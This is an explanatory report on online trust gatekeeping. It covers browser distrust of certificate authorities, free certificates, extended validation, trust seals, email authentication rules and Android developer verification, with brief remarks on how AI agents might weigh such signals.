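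### Who can remove an issuer

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep the most important lists of accepted roots. Authorities and browser makers agree on minimum rules in the CA/Browser Forum, but each browser maker decides for itself which authorities to trust. Removal from one popular browser can ruin an authority, because few website owners will buy a certificate that many of their visitors' browsers reject.

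Symantec was among the largest certificate authorities when Google decided to remove it. AppViewX's *How Does Google Chrome Make The Decision To Distrust A Certificate Authority* attributes the decision to Symantec repeatedly issuing certificates improperly. Chrome phased out Symantec's old certificates during 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

Google decided in 2024 to stop trusting Entrust's certificates in Chrome because of Entrust's poor record of following the rules. Sectigo's *Google to distrust Entrust SSL/TLS certificates* (2024) mentions very late revocations and repeated lapses in security standards. Google said the incidents had "eroded confidence" in Entrust's competence, reliability and integrity, according to *Google cuts ties with Entrust in Chrome over trust issues* (2024). Sectigo also sells certificates, and its article invites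 Entrust's customers to get in touch.

Chrome rejected only Entrust certificates whose earliest log receipt was dated after 11 November 2024. Older ones kept working until they expired, so customers had time to switch. The log receipts made this cut-off hard to cheat, because an authority can put any date on a certificate but cannot backdate a log's signature. Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-offs later that month. DigiNotar's customers had no such grace period, because nobody could tell which of its certificates were genuine.

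Browser makers can also act within hours. On 17 October 2026, a researcher named Wayne showed that he had the private keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to the Indian company eMudhra by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key. According to MK's *eMudhra certificates carried keys anyone could guess, forcing a global cleanup*, anyone could recover the keys in under a second. With one of them, an attacker could have impersonated any website. Chrome and Firefox blocked all eight authorities that day, Apple followed on the 19th and Microsoft on the 20th, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) adds that Chrome users did not need to update or restart their browsers.

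Much other software ignores revocation lists and needed an update before it would reject the eight intermediates. The same disclosure page gives patched versions of Ubuntu's root list and the programming language Go, and a test for curl, a common tool for fetching web pages. AI agents often use such software, so an operator that relies on an old library for this check may still accept an authority that every major browser has rejected.

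Browser makers can also exclude authorities' keys for technical reasons. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published on 3 December, says that Google plans to make Chrome stop trusting authorities' keys of one type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of Google's move to cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. Site owners whose certificates depend on such a key have a little over three months to replace them, or their visitors will see a full-page warning.

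Google runs its own certificate authority, so it sets terms for its competitors. Public evidence limits how arbitrary its decisions can be. Mozilla, for instance, conducts its inquiries into authorities on an open website, where Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2026) was still an active case on 10 November. An authority that disagrees with a browser maker can argue there, but the only independent body it can appeal to is a court.

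### How refusal became affordable

In 2015, 30% to 45% of page visits in Chrome used HTTPS (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025, *HTTPS by default*). A browser that stopped users at every unencrypted page would have interrupted more than half of their visits, nearly all of them to honest sites. Many site owners had never obtained a certificate because it cost money and someone had to install and renew it by hand.

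Let's Encrypt, which issued its first publicly trusted certificate in September 2015, removed most of the burden of getting a certificate by making it free and automating the process. The site's server requests a certificate and receives a random string, which it publishes at a specified location under the site's address. Let's Encrypt fetches the string, concludes that the applicant controls the address, and issues the certificate without checking who owns the site. The server repeats the process before the certificate expires.

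ISRG's *10 years* (2025), by the nonprofit behind Let's Encrypt, gives the service's growth:

| Date | Certificates issued by Let's Encrypt |
|---|---|
| March 2016 | One million in total |
| September 2018 | One million a day |
| 2020 | One billion in total |
| Late 2025 | Often ten million a day |

Around 2020, HTTPS accounted for 95 to 99% of page visits in Chrome. The Firefox figures are lower, and Willison (2025) cites a rise from 39% at the start of 2016 to about 80% in December 2025. ISRG (2025) acknowledges in its annual report that Let's Encrypt was not the only cause. Browsers also put some pressure on sites to adopt HTTPS. Chrome began labelling all HTTP pages "Not Secure" in 2018, while the encrypted share was still rising.

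According to DeBlasio and colleagues, Chrome could do no more than show a label without making the web unpleasant to use. But users often overlooked the label, and it appeared only after their data had been sent unprotected. Asking users for permission before sending the data avoids both problems. Google offered this as an optional setting in 2022, planned to turn it on in April 2026 for more than a billion users who had chosen extra protection, and made it the default for everyone in October.

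By then, few honest sites would still trigger Chrome's warning about insecure sites. In a trial that Thompson and colleagues describe, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95% of users saw fewer than three. Chrome does not repeat the warning for an insecure site that the user visits regularly, and users can turn the feature off.

Google also exempted private addresses, such as the settings page of a home router. Certificates for these addresses are not easy to get, because thousands of networks use the same address and no single owner can prove control of it. The exemption matters most on Linux, where HTTPS accounted for 84% of all visits but nearly 97% of visits to public sites. Without the exemption, Chrome would have repeatedly warned people about equipment for which there was no practical way to get a certificate.

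Free certificates have concentrated the issuing of credentials. Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates than any other authority, and the number of websites it serves rose from 492 million to 762 million in one year, according to ISRG's 2025 annual report. If browser makers had to remove it as abruptly as they removed DigiNotar, hundreds of millions of honest sites would fail the check until they found another issuer. The threat of removal is therefore less credible against Let's Encrypt than against a small authority. When Let's Encrypt entered the market, browsers did not yet trust its root certificate, so an established authority, IdenTrust, signed for it. ISRG says it could not have launched the service otherwise.

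### What a certificate leaves unproved

Certificates are cheap enough for swindlers to afford. The security firm PhishLabs found HTTPS on 84% of phishing sites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or card details, in the last quarter of 2020. If 5% of sites are dishonest, and 84% of those and 95% of honest sites have a certificate, then finding one lowers the chance that a site is dishonest only from 5% to 4.4%. Finding none raises it to about 14%, but few sites lack a certificate.

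The certificate still stops an attacker on the network from posing as the glove shop or reading the practice's card number, but it doesn't protect the practice if the shop itself is the attacker. In June 2019, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center told people not to trust a site just because it displayed a padlock or "https".

Extended validation was meant to fill part of this gap. The certificate authority checks that a legally registered company runs the site and puts the company's name in the certificate. The check takes days or weeks. Browsers used to display the name beside the address.

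In 2017, the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. The payment company of the same name is incorporated in Delaware. Carroll paid $100 for the registration and $77 for an extended-validation certificate from the authority Comodo (Willison, 2017). The process took less than an hour of his time, according to Bram.us' *Extended Validation Is Broken* (2018). Apple's Safari browser then displayed "Stripe, Inc" in place of his site's address.

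Comodo revoked Carroll's certificate at least four months after issuing it, although every fact in it was true. His site carried an essay about the problem rather than a copy of Stripe's pages. Sectigo defended the revocation in *On Comodo CA's recent revocation of an SSL certificate* (2018), arguing that the rules prohibit misleading certificates. When Hardeman (2018) complained on Mozilla's policy list that another authority had since certified the Kentucky company, Ryan Sleevi, another participant, replied that the new certificate fully complied with the guidelines.

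Most people did not look at the company name. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, hid it from 1% of users of Chrome's main version for two weeks and compared them with another 1% who still saw it. Each group contained millions of users. On sites with these certificates, users submitted forms at a rate of 43.49% without the name and 43.45% with it. They accepted the browser's offer to fill in card details 55.9% of the time without the name and 55.5% with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. After the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons, one of the 20 most visited sites with these certificates had significantly fewer visits per user.

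The same researchers showed 1,242 people in the United States and Britain a login page for PayPal or the bank HSBC, in some cases with the wrong country code beside the company name. In every group, at most 8% of the Americans and 5% of the British mentioned an odd country code. The field experiment used genuine sites at their real addresses, so it did not test whether a missing name would have made people suspicious of a strange address. All the researchers worked for Google, which was deciding whether to keep displaying company names.

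Safari dropped the company name in 2018. Chrome and Firefox moved it out of the address bar in the autumn of 2019. Chromium, the project behind Chrome, said that the display did not protect users as intended and could show "actively confusing company names".

An AI agent could do better than those users by reading the company name and country in every certificate. But it would still have to know that the payments company Stripe is the one in Delaware. The name may also differ from the brand, as when the certificate for the budgeting site mint.com named Intuit Inc. An agent that refused every mismatch would therefore turn away honest businesses. It couldn't safely accept every registered company either, because Carroll's was registered too.

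### Edelman's study of trust seals

TRUSTe and BBBOnLine tried to certify websites' privacy practices. Sites paid a fee to display a seal, which shoppers tended to read as a general sign of honesty. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with a seal were safer than sites without one.

He took about half a million of the most visited websites and used ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave a different email address to each form it found and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs that sites offered on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman then compared the ratings with the two organisations' membership lists:

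| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, so the seal should have made shoppers more wary. The result held when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

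Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A site that expects visitors to distrust it has more reason to buy a seal, and an issuer that relies largely on what applicants say about themselves will not stop it. The sites that TRUSTe certified also paid its fees. It had revoked two certifications in ten years, and of 3,416 complaints since January 2003, it found none that required a member to change anything. Edelman also expected quality to fall as untrustworthy sites exploited the reputation early members had built. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 had a bad SiteAdvisor rating, compared with 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006. But he had no ratings from the earlier years, so he assumed that sites had always behaved as they did when SiteAdvisor tested them.

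TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an earlier version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. Its standards covered informed consent to the use of personal data, whereas SiteAdvisor measured spam, spyware and scams. Edelman concedes that a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still meet TRUSTe's rules. He also discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. Sites with the seal may have met TRUSTe's standards, but the seal would have misled shoppers who took it as evidence that a site was honest.

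BBBOnLine's privacy seal did better, probably because BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. But with only three untrustworthy holders, the seal's advantage over the rest of the web was not statistically significant. The extra checking was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy seals and later closed the scheme to new applicants. An agent that dealt only with seal holders would have avoided all but three of the untrustworthy sites in Edelman's data, but it would also have refused 99.9% of the trustworthy ones.

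## Email authentication

Email's original design does not check who sends a message, so anyone can put any address in the "From" line. Three later additions, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a receiving mail server test whether a message comes from the domain in that line (the part of the address after the @ sign). Their use was optional for years, but since 2024 the largest free mailbox services have been rejecting bulk mail that fails these tests.

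### How the checks work on one message

Suppose the dental practice's glove supplier emails an invoice from billing@gloves.example to the practice's Gmail address. Like a paper letter, the message has one sender's address on the envelope and another at the top of the page. Mail servers use the envelope to deliver the message, while the practice sees only the address at the top, called the From address. *Forward Pass* (2023), a study of email forwarding, notes that the two addresses can differ for honest reasons, such as forwarding, or dishonest ones, such as phishing.

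SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the server that delivers an email. The owner of gloves.example uses the public directory where computers look up domains to publish a list of the internet addresses that may send the domain's mail. Gmail's server takes the domain from the email's envelope and checks whether the address delivering the invoice is on that domain's list.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks the message. The supplier's server adds a digital signature that includes the signing domain's name, and Gmail verifies the signature with a public key that the supplier publishes in the same directory.

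Neither SPF nor DKIM protects the From line. A swindler who owns swindler.example can list a server for that domain, sign with its key and still write billing@gloves.example in the From line. Both checks pass because they test swindler.example, not gloves.example. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) prevents this by requiring at least one of them to pass for a domain that matches the From address.

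The domain's owner also publishes a request about how receivers should handle messages that fail. The owner can ask for no action ("none"), ask receivers to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder ("quarantine"), or ask them to refuse it ("reject"). Receivers can send the owner regular reports, which reveal forgeries and mistakes in the owner's set-up. *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2025) leaves the final decision to the receiver. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, adopted this specification in May 2026, according to *IETF publishes updated DMARC specification* (2026).

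A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the domain. Herr and Levine stress that it is not evidence of the message's value or the owner's character. An invoice for gloves that the practice never ordered could pass all three checks, just as a fraudulent shop can hold a valid website certificate. DMARC also doesn't stop a sender from using a domain that looks like the supplier's or displaying a false name beside a genuine address.

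### From optional to required

Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail in 2022. In October 2023, Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced stricter rules for bulk senders. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time as Google, and Microsoft followed a year later. Google's *Email sender guidelines*, Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* and Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* set out the main requirements:

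| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes | Personal Gmail | Yahoo's consumer services, including AOL | Outlook.com, Hotmail and Live |
| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Threshold for bulk senders | About 5,000 messages a day | Unpublished | About 5,000 messages a day |
| Authentication for bulk senders | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
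| Authentication for others | SPF or DKIM | SPF or DKIM | Recommended |
| Limit on spam complaints | 0.3% | 0.3% | None in these rules |

All three companies accept a DMARC record in which the domain owner requests no action on mail that fails the check. Google and Yahoo also require bulk senders to let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the bulk-sender threshold once remains a bulk sender permanently, and mail from its subdomains counts towards the total.

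Microsoft originally planned to send bulk mail that failed authentication to the junk folder from 5 May 2025 and to reject it later. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that rejection began on 5 May, although Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step. Recipients cannot opt out, and Microsoft's *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders* explains that adding a sender to a personal safe list does not exempt its mail. Browser users, by contrast, can usually click past a certificate warning.

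Microsoft's rules cover only consumer mailboxes. The company explained to a reader of its *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (2025) that businesses often route mail in complicated ways that can break DMARC. Another reader objected that senders have complicated arrangements too, and that Microsoft had given them far too little time to comply.

In November 2025, Google began rejecting more of the mail that breaks its rules, either temporarily or permanently. New bulk domains face a faster timetable than established ones. Only SPF or DKIM has to match the From address now, but Google says it will probably require both to match eventually.

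### The fall in unauthenticated mail

Kumaran reported that the number of unauthenticated messages reaching Gmail users fell by 75% after the 2022 requirement. *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, published by Valimail, which sells email authentication, cites Google figures showing a further 65% fall after the 2024 rules and 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. If the 65% and 265 billion figures cover the same period, the total fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion.

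These figures count unauthenticated mail, not fraud. The count falls when a spammer gives up, but it falls just as much when a spammer sets up SPF and DKIM or when Gmail refuses an honest club's newsletter. Kumaran writes that the earlier requirement helped block billions of malicious messages, but he gives no figure for legitimate messages lost.

The rules did lead many domain owners to publish DMARC records. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* surveyed the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found 458,467 such records. Only 46.9% of those records requested quarantine or rejection for all failing mail. The most common record, which 58,064 domains published verbatim, requests no action and no reports.

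Berezin's claim that such a record protects nobody is slightly too harsh, because Microsoft expects every message from a bulk sender's domain to pass DMARC, whatever policy the owner has published. But a small glove supplier below the bulk-sender threshold doesn't get that protection, so it must rely on a stricter policy or the receiver's other filters to stop forgers.

### Mailing lists and forwarded mail

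In 2014, Yahoo and AOL began asking other mail services to reject any message that used their users' addresses but failed DMARC. This blocked some forgeries, but also legitimate mail sent through intermediaries.

Suppose a Yahoo user posts to a mailing list. The list's server adds a footer and sends the message to subscribers, leaving the user's address in the From line. SPF can now pass only for the list's domain, which does not match yahoo.com, and Yahoo's DKIM signature fails because the footer has changed the signed text. The message therefore fails DMARC, and any mail service that follows Yahoo's request rejects it.

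Some subscribers not only miss that message but may also be removed from the list, because, as Herr and Levine explain, its software may take the rejections as a sign that their addresses no longer work. These subscribers neither sent the message nor chose the policy that blocked it. Yahoo's *FAQs* acknowledges that its policy can interfere with uses of an address that the user has authorised but that receivers cannot verify.

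List operators adapted by putting the list's own address in the From line, or by turning bob@example.com into something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example. The message then passes DMARC, but the check confirms the list's domain instead of Bob's.

Forwarding causes a similar problem. If a graduate's university address forwards mail to a personal mailbox, the message arrives from the university's server, which is not on the original sender's SPF list. A DKIM signature usually survives if the university doesn't alter the message, so senders that use only SPF are most at risk. A customer commenting on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* had bought event tickets using a forwarding address more than 20 years old, and the account verification message never reached Outlook.com. The customer blamed the new rules, but the message may have gone missing for another reason.

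Martin (2016), in *DMARC Indirect Email Interop Issues*, judged that the effect could be significant for a "select subset" of email. To limit the damage, the 2026 standard tells receivers not to reject a message solely because the domain's policy is "reject", and to treat it as suspicious if they have no other evidence. It also advises against that policy for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. EasyDMARC's *Forget DMARCbis. It’s just DMARC Now* reports Herr's point that the policy has always been a request that receivers may decline.

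Herr and Levine doubt that the advice will change much, because few receivers make allowances for indirect mail. Google does exempt forwarded and mailing-list messages from its requirement that the From address match. ARC, a technical remedy that lets a forwarder pass on the results of the original checks, has existed for years but is not widely used.

### Small servers and large providers

An organisation can run its own mail server or pay another company to handle its mail. Berezin found that the share of popular domains with their own servers fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. By then, Google received mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%. The next largest provider that Berezin identified had 1.9%.

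An earlier study, *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021), found the same trend among 93,538 consistently popular domains between 2017 and 2021. The share running their own servers fell from 11.7% to 7.9%, while Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8%. Liu and colleagues checked the servers' certificates and greetings as well as their names, which reveals some domains that appear to run their own mail but use Google. Berezin relied mainly on names, so his figures probably overstate how many domains run their own servers. Both studies show the decline starting before 2024, so the bulk-sender rules did not start it.

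Mail hosting is less concentrated among ordinary domains. DNS Archive's *State of Email DNS 2026*, which covers 30 million of them, attributes about three-quarters of the market to hundreds of regional registrars, hosting companies and self-hosted servers. But a count of domains understates the power of the largest providers, because gmail.com counts as one domain however many people use it. According to tech360.tv, Gmail has more than 2.5 billion active users.

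For people who run small servers, authenticating mail may be easier than getting it accepted. Sean Kamath, who runs two servers for his family, commented on Berezin's article that Google usually marks his mail as spam and that Hotmail says he is on a block list. Berezin replied that Microsoft does remove small senders from its list, but that requests sometimes get no answer or a standard one. Microsoft also warns that it may refuse connections from internet addresses that providers reassign between customers, as is common with home broadband. A notice on its support site describes a fault that may cause it to temporarily reject mail from some addresses more often. These reports show that honest senders have trouble, but not how often.

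The providers reply that the requirements are modest and open to anyone. Kumaran calls them "basic email hygiene" and notes that many senders already met most of them. A domain's owner can create the keys and publish the records without getting approval or buying a credential from an issuer. Herr and Levine write that DMARC avoids third parties so that it can work at internet scale. Google also sends rejected senders an error code that identifies the failed check.

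This is a good answer to complaints about authentication, which costs little beyond a domain name and some technical help. It is a weaker answer to Kamath, because a receiver can still send correctly authenticated mail to the spam folder. Neither Google nor Yahoo keeps a list of approved senders that guarantees delivery to the inbox. Email therefore has no equivalent of a certificate authority, but the large mailbox companies still control which mail reaches their users' inboxes.

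### Spam that passes the checks

A spammer can register a domain, set up all three checks correctly and pass them from the first day, as easily as a club or small shop can. Large mail services rarely publish how much spam each check stops, partly because the figures could help spammers, so outsiders cannot tell how common this is.

Abuse of trusted senders is harder to stop. Many businesses send receipts and newsletters through shared mail services. If a fraudster gains access to such a service or to an honest customer's account, the fraudulent messages can pass the checks and benefit from the other customers' good record. A receiver that blocks the whole service also blocks its honest customers. Google therefore holds mail services responsible for their clients' conduct and tells them to remove spammers immediately.

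Carelessly written SPF lists add to the problem. According to Herr and Levine, receivers used to enforce SPF so loosely that many domain owners listed very large ranges of internet addresses. A message may therefore pass SPF even if it comes from a server the owner has never used.

### Reputation and gradual admission

Authentication lets receivers attach complaints to the right domain, but they need more than that to decide whether people want a message. Yahoo combines a domain's reputation with those of the sending address, its network and the links in the message.

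Google asks senders to keep spam complaints below 0.1% and never to reach 0.3%. For 5,000 messages, those limits are five and 15 complaints. A bulk sender that goes above 0.3% cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until it stays below that rate for seven days in a row. Taken literally, the limit is hard on small senders, since one complaint exceeds 0.3% for anyone who sends fewer than 334 messages in a day.

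A sender can easily shed a bad reputation by registering a new domain, a form of whitewashing, so Google admits new senders on limited terms. It advises them to start by sending a few messages to people who want their mail, then increase the volume slowly. If a sender without a history of large mailings suddenly doubles its volume, Google may slow its mail or lower its reputation. When a sender exceeds its quota, Google returns a temporary error and advises it to stop sending for at least ten minutes, then resume with a single connection.

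Slow delivery works like the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, since a spammer faces the delay again with each new domain. The limit also reduces the possible harm. If a new domain can send only 500 messages before complaints arrive, a fraud can reach at most 500 people through it.

Google also limits mail from each IP address, because a spammer can hold many domains. This can hurt honest senders that share an address, because when one uses up the quota, the others have to stop sending too. Yahoo invites new senders with delivery problems to ask for a review. It may then adjust their reputation, but does not promise to deliver their mail to the inbox.

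### Signed telephone calls

Telephone companies in the United States use a similar system, called STIR/SHAKEN, to make caller ID harder to fake. The caller's phone company signs the call and gives it one of three ratings. The highest means that the company knows the customer and has established the customer's right to use the number. The middle rating means that it knows only the customer, and the lowest means that it knows only where the call entered its network. The recipient's phone company checks the signature. Older equipment can strip the signature from a legitimate call, so refusing every unsigned call would block legitimate callers. Many robocalls carry valid signatures, some with the highest rating, because a robocaller can be a genuine customer with a properly rented number. Estimates of the share of robocalls with valid signatures depend on which companies' calls the researchers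 count. A signature still helps investigators find the phone company that put the call on the network.

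## App stores and developer verification

Since 30 September 2026, Android phones in four countries have checked whether an app's developer has proved their identity to Google, even if the app comes from another company's store. In 2027, Google will extend the check to the rest of the world and to every source of apps.

A company that controls a phone's software can keep out harmful apps in three ways. It can identify developers, so that somebody is answerable for each app. It can review apps by scanning their code and having staff try them. And it can block installation from anywhere but its own store, so that developers can't avoid the identity check or the review.

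Apple requires iPhone developers to pay $99 a year and verify their identity. It reviews each app and update, and in most countries ordinary users can get apps only from its App Store. Google identifies developers and reviews apps in its own store, Google Play, but Android phones have long accepted apps from other stores and websites too, which is called sideloading. Google's Play Protect scans sideloaded apps for malware, but until 2026 the developers of those apps did not have to tell Google who they were.

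The new rule extends identity checks to the developers of these apps. Help Net Security's *Android developers just got a new verification layer* reports that Google intends the checks to confirm who the developer is, not to assess what the app contains.

### What developers must submit

Google's *Register for full distribution* asks individuals for their legal name and address, a government photo ID, proof of address, an email address and a phone number. Organisations also need a verified website, official documents and a D-U-N-S number. Dun & Bradstreet, a business information company, issues this number for free, but it can take 28 days to arrive. Registration costs $25, and Google estimates that it takes ten minutes for a developer who has everything ready.

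The developer then links each app to this identity. Every Android app has a package name, such as com.example.gloves, and a digital signature made with the developer's private key. According to Google's *Register on Android Developer Console*, the developer enters the package name and a fingerprint of the key. If the name is already in use, Google supplies a snippet of text, and the developer adds it to a copy of the app, signs the copy and uploads it. Signing the copy proves that the developer controls the key, like the signed challenge in the glove seller's case. When somebody installs the app, a Google service on the phone checks whether a verified developer has registered it.

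The first stage applies only in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and only to apps from seven stores. These are Google's own store and those of Honor, Oppo, Samsung, Transsion, Vivo and Xiaomi (Google, 2026). *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the worldwide extension starts in January 2027 with the same seven companies and reaches all other sources over several months. By November 2026, developers had registered millions of apps, which accounted for more than 99% of Android installs.

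### Ways around the requirement

Google announced the plan in August 2025. Programmers could always install unregistered apps with ADB, a tool that controls a phone from a computer. After protests, Google worked out two further routes, which Google's *Android developer verification* sets beside full registration:

| Route | What the developer provides | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Full distribution | Identity documents and $25 | Installs as before |
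| Limited distribution | An email address | Accepts an invitation |
| Unregistered, "advanced flow" | Nothing | Completes a one-time setup that takes a day |
| Unregistered, ADB | Nothing | Connects the phone to a computer |

Limited distribution is for students and hobbyists. Google first capped it at 20 devices and later raised the cap to 50, enough for a school club but not for a widely used app. Companies that install apps on their own managed phones are exempt as well.

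The advanced flow is a defence against fraud in which a caller talks the victim through installing malware. Google's *Frequently asked questions* describes the steps. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings, confirms that nobody is coaching them, and restarts the phone, which cuts off any call or remote connection. A day later, the user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and chooses to allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely. Each later installation still brings up a warning. The setting carries over to the user's next phone.

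Keep Android Open, a campaign against the rule, counts nine steps in the process for installing unregistered apps and argues that Google designed them so that almost nobody would finish. It also points out that the process runs through Google Play Services, which Google can change without updating the operating system. In August 2026, the campaign complained that the process still existed only as a blog post and mock-ups. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 1 October that users could still install unregistered apps through it.

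A day's delay probably protects a victim on the phone to a swindler better than another warning would, because the fraud depends on rushing the victim. An experienced user has to wait that day only once. When the seven-day option expires, the phone blocks updates to unregistered apps as well as new installations, so a legitimate app already on the phone can miss a security fix.

### Google's malware comparison

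Forsythe (2026) justifies the rule in *Android developer verification* with an analysis that found "over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play". Forsythe manages Android app safety at Google, which had given the ratio as 50 in August 2025.

Forsythe doesn't explain what Google counted. The ratio might compare the number of malicious apps, the number of times people installed them, or the share of installs that were malicious. A criminal can generate a slightly different copy of one malicious app for every victim, so counting apps would exaggerate the danger outside Play. If people install far fewer apps from outside Play than from inside, counting malicious installs would understate the danger.

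In its security report for 2018, Google found harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that used only Play, and at eight times that rate, or about 0.6%, on devices that had also installed apps from elsewhere. But people who sideload may take more risks in general, and some of their harmful apps may have come from Play. Play Protect identified 13 million new malicious apps outside Play in 2024 and, according to TechRadar's *Google rejected nearly two million Android apps*, 27 million in 2025. The increase could mean more malware, more copies of the same malware, or better scanning.

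Slashdot's *Google Stops Malicious Apps With 'AI-Powered Threat Detection' and Continuous Scanning* quotes the best figure for Google's case. Google found that more than 95% of installs of the major malware families that exploit permissions closely linked to financial fraud came through web browsers, messaging apps and file managers. This is good evidence about where such malware comes from, but it doesn't show what share of sideloaded apps is harmful.

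Even a true ratio of 90 wouldn't settle whether refusal is worthwhile. Suppose, with invented rates, that one in 10,000 installs of registered apps is malicious and 90 in 10,000 installs of unregistered ones. If registered apps make up 99% of installs, a million installs look like this:

| | Harmless | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 989,901 | 99 |
| Unregistered | 9,910 | 90 |

Blocking every unregistered app would stop 90 malicious installs and 9,910 harmless ones, but more than half of all malicious installs would still go through. Blocking might be justified if the 90 victims would have lost their savings and most of the other users would lose only a game. It is easier to justify with the advanced flow, because determined users can still install the harmless apps.

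### Identification or review?

Google Play differs from other sources of Android apps in more than its identity check, so we can't tell from the malware gap between them which control produced it. Help Net Security's *Google cleans house, bans 80,000 developer accounts from the Play Store* credits developer verification along with pre-review checks and testing requirements.

Google began stricter identity checks on Play in 2023, and the figures since then give a hint. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers* gives three years of them:

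| | Accounts banned | Apps blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 333,000 | 2.28 million |
| 2024 | 158,000 | 2.36 million |
| 2025 | 80,000 | 1.75 million |

Bans fell by 76%, while blocked apps fell by 23%. This pattern would be consistent with identity checks making throwaway accounts harder to open. But Google also used more AI in its review during these years, and bans may have fallen because it caught fewer offenders.

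A cleaner test would compare unreviewed apps from verified developers with unreviewed apps from unverified ones. The first stage of the roll-out cannot provide that test, because it covers seven established stores and leaves out browsers and messaging apps, which deliver nearly all fraud-linked malware according to Google's figures.

Google argues for identification on the grounds that a developer whose malicious app it removes can now come back the same day under a new name. This argument does not depend on verified developers being honest. Google's remedy for this problem, known as whitewashing, resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-only names and has the same weakness, which is that people may lend or sell their identities. The Keep Android Open campaign objects that malware authors can register too. They evidently do, since in 2025, two years after the stricter checks began, Google banned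 80,000 Play accounts that had tried to publish harmful apps. The $25 fee will not deter a fraud ring, but needing another person's documents after each ban might. Google has not published an estimate of that effect.

### Harmful apps that passed review

App store review also misses malicious apps. Android Authority's *If Google is serious about Android scams, there's a bigger problem* (2026) cites the security firm Zscaler, which found 239 malicious apps on Google Play with 42 million downloads between June 2024 and May 2025. In 2025, a team called Satori found another 224, with more than 38 million downloads. On average, each app was downloaded over 170,000 times before researchers exposed it, a reach few scammers could achieve by persuading people to sideload an app.

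The apps Satori found show how a developer can get past a reviewer. They fetched malicious code only if the user had come to the store through an advertisement. Anyone who opened the store page directly, as a reviewer probably would, got a harmless app. The malicious version used the phone to commit advertising fraud, which harms advertisers but is much less serious for the phone's owner than theft from their bank account.

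Android Authority argues that Google Play's good reputation makes malicious apps there more dangerous, because people who would hesitate to install a file from a website install apps from Play without hesitating. Its writer recalls sending her mother a genuine Huawei app to sideload, and the phone's warning made her mother ask if it was safe. A relative, however, had installed an app from Play that secretly mined cryptocurrency.

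Apple's reviewers miss things too. Eric Friedman, who led an anti-fraud team at Apple, compared app review to "bringing a plastic butter knife to a gun fight" in an internal message that came out in Epic's lawsuit against the company. Apple says publicly that sideloading would be far worse. Its paper *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* cites 15 to 47 times as many malware infections on Android as on the iPhone, and says that third-party stores don't vet apps well enough. Apple's concern is reasonable, but Android phones also differ from iPhones in other ways, including how soon they receive security updates, so sideloading may not explain the whole gap.

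### F-Droid's objections

F-Droid, a non-profit store for free and open-source Android apps, reviews software without asking for developers' legal identities. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* describes how F-Droid takes an app's public source code, checks that it meets open-source principles, compiles it and signs the result with F-Droid's own key. Under Google's new rule, an app that F-Droid has inspected won't install normally if its developer wants to stay anonymous, even though an app that nobody has reviewed will if its developer has proved their identity.

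The signature is another difficulty. F-Droid says it cannot make volunteers register with Google and has no right to register their apps as its own, because whoever registers a package name controls it. Under Google's rules for shared names, if the developer's own version has more than half of an app's installs, the developer has priority, and F-Droid would have to ask for an exception or rename its version.

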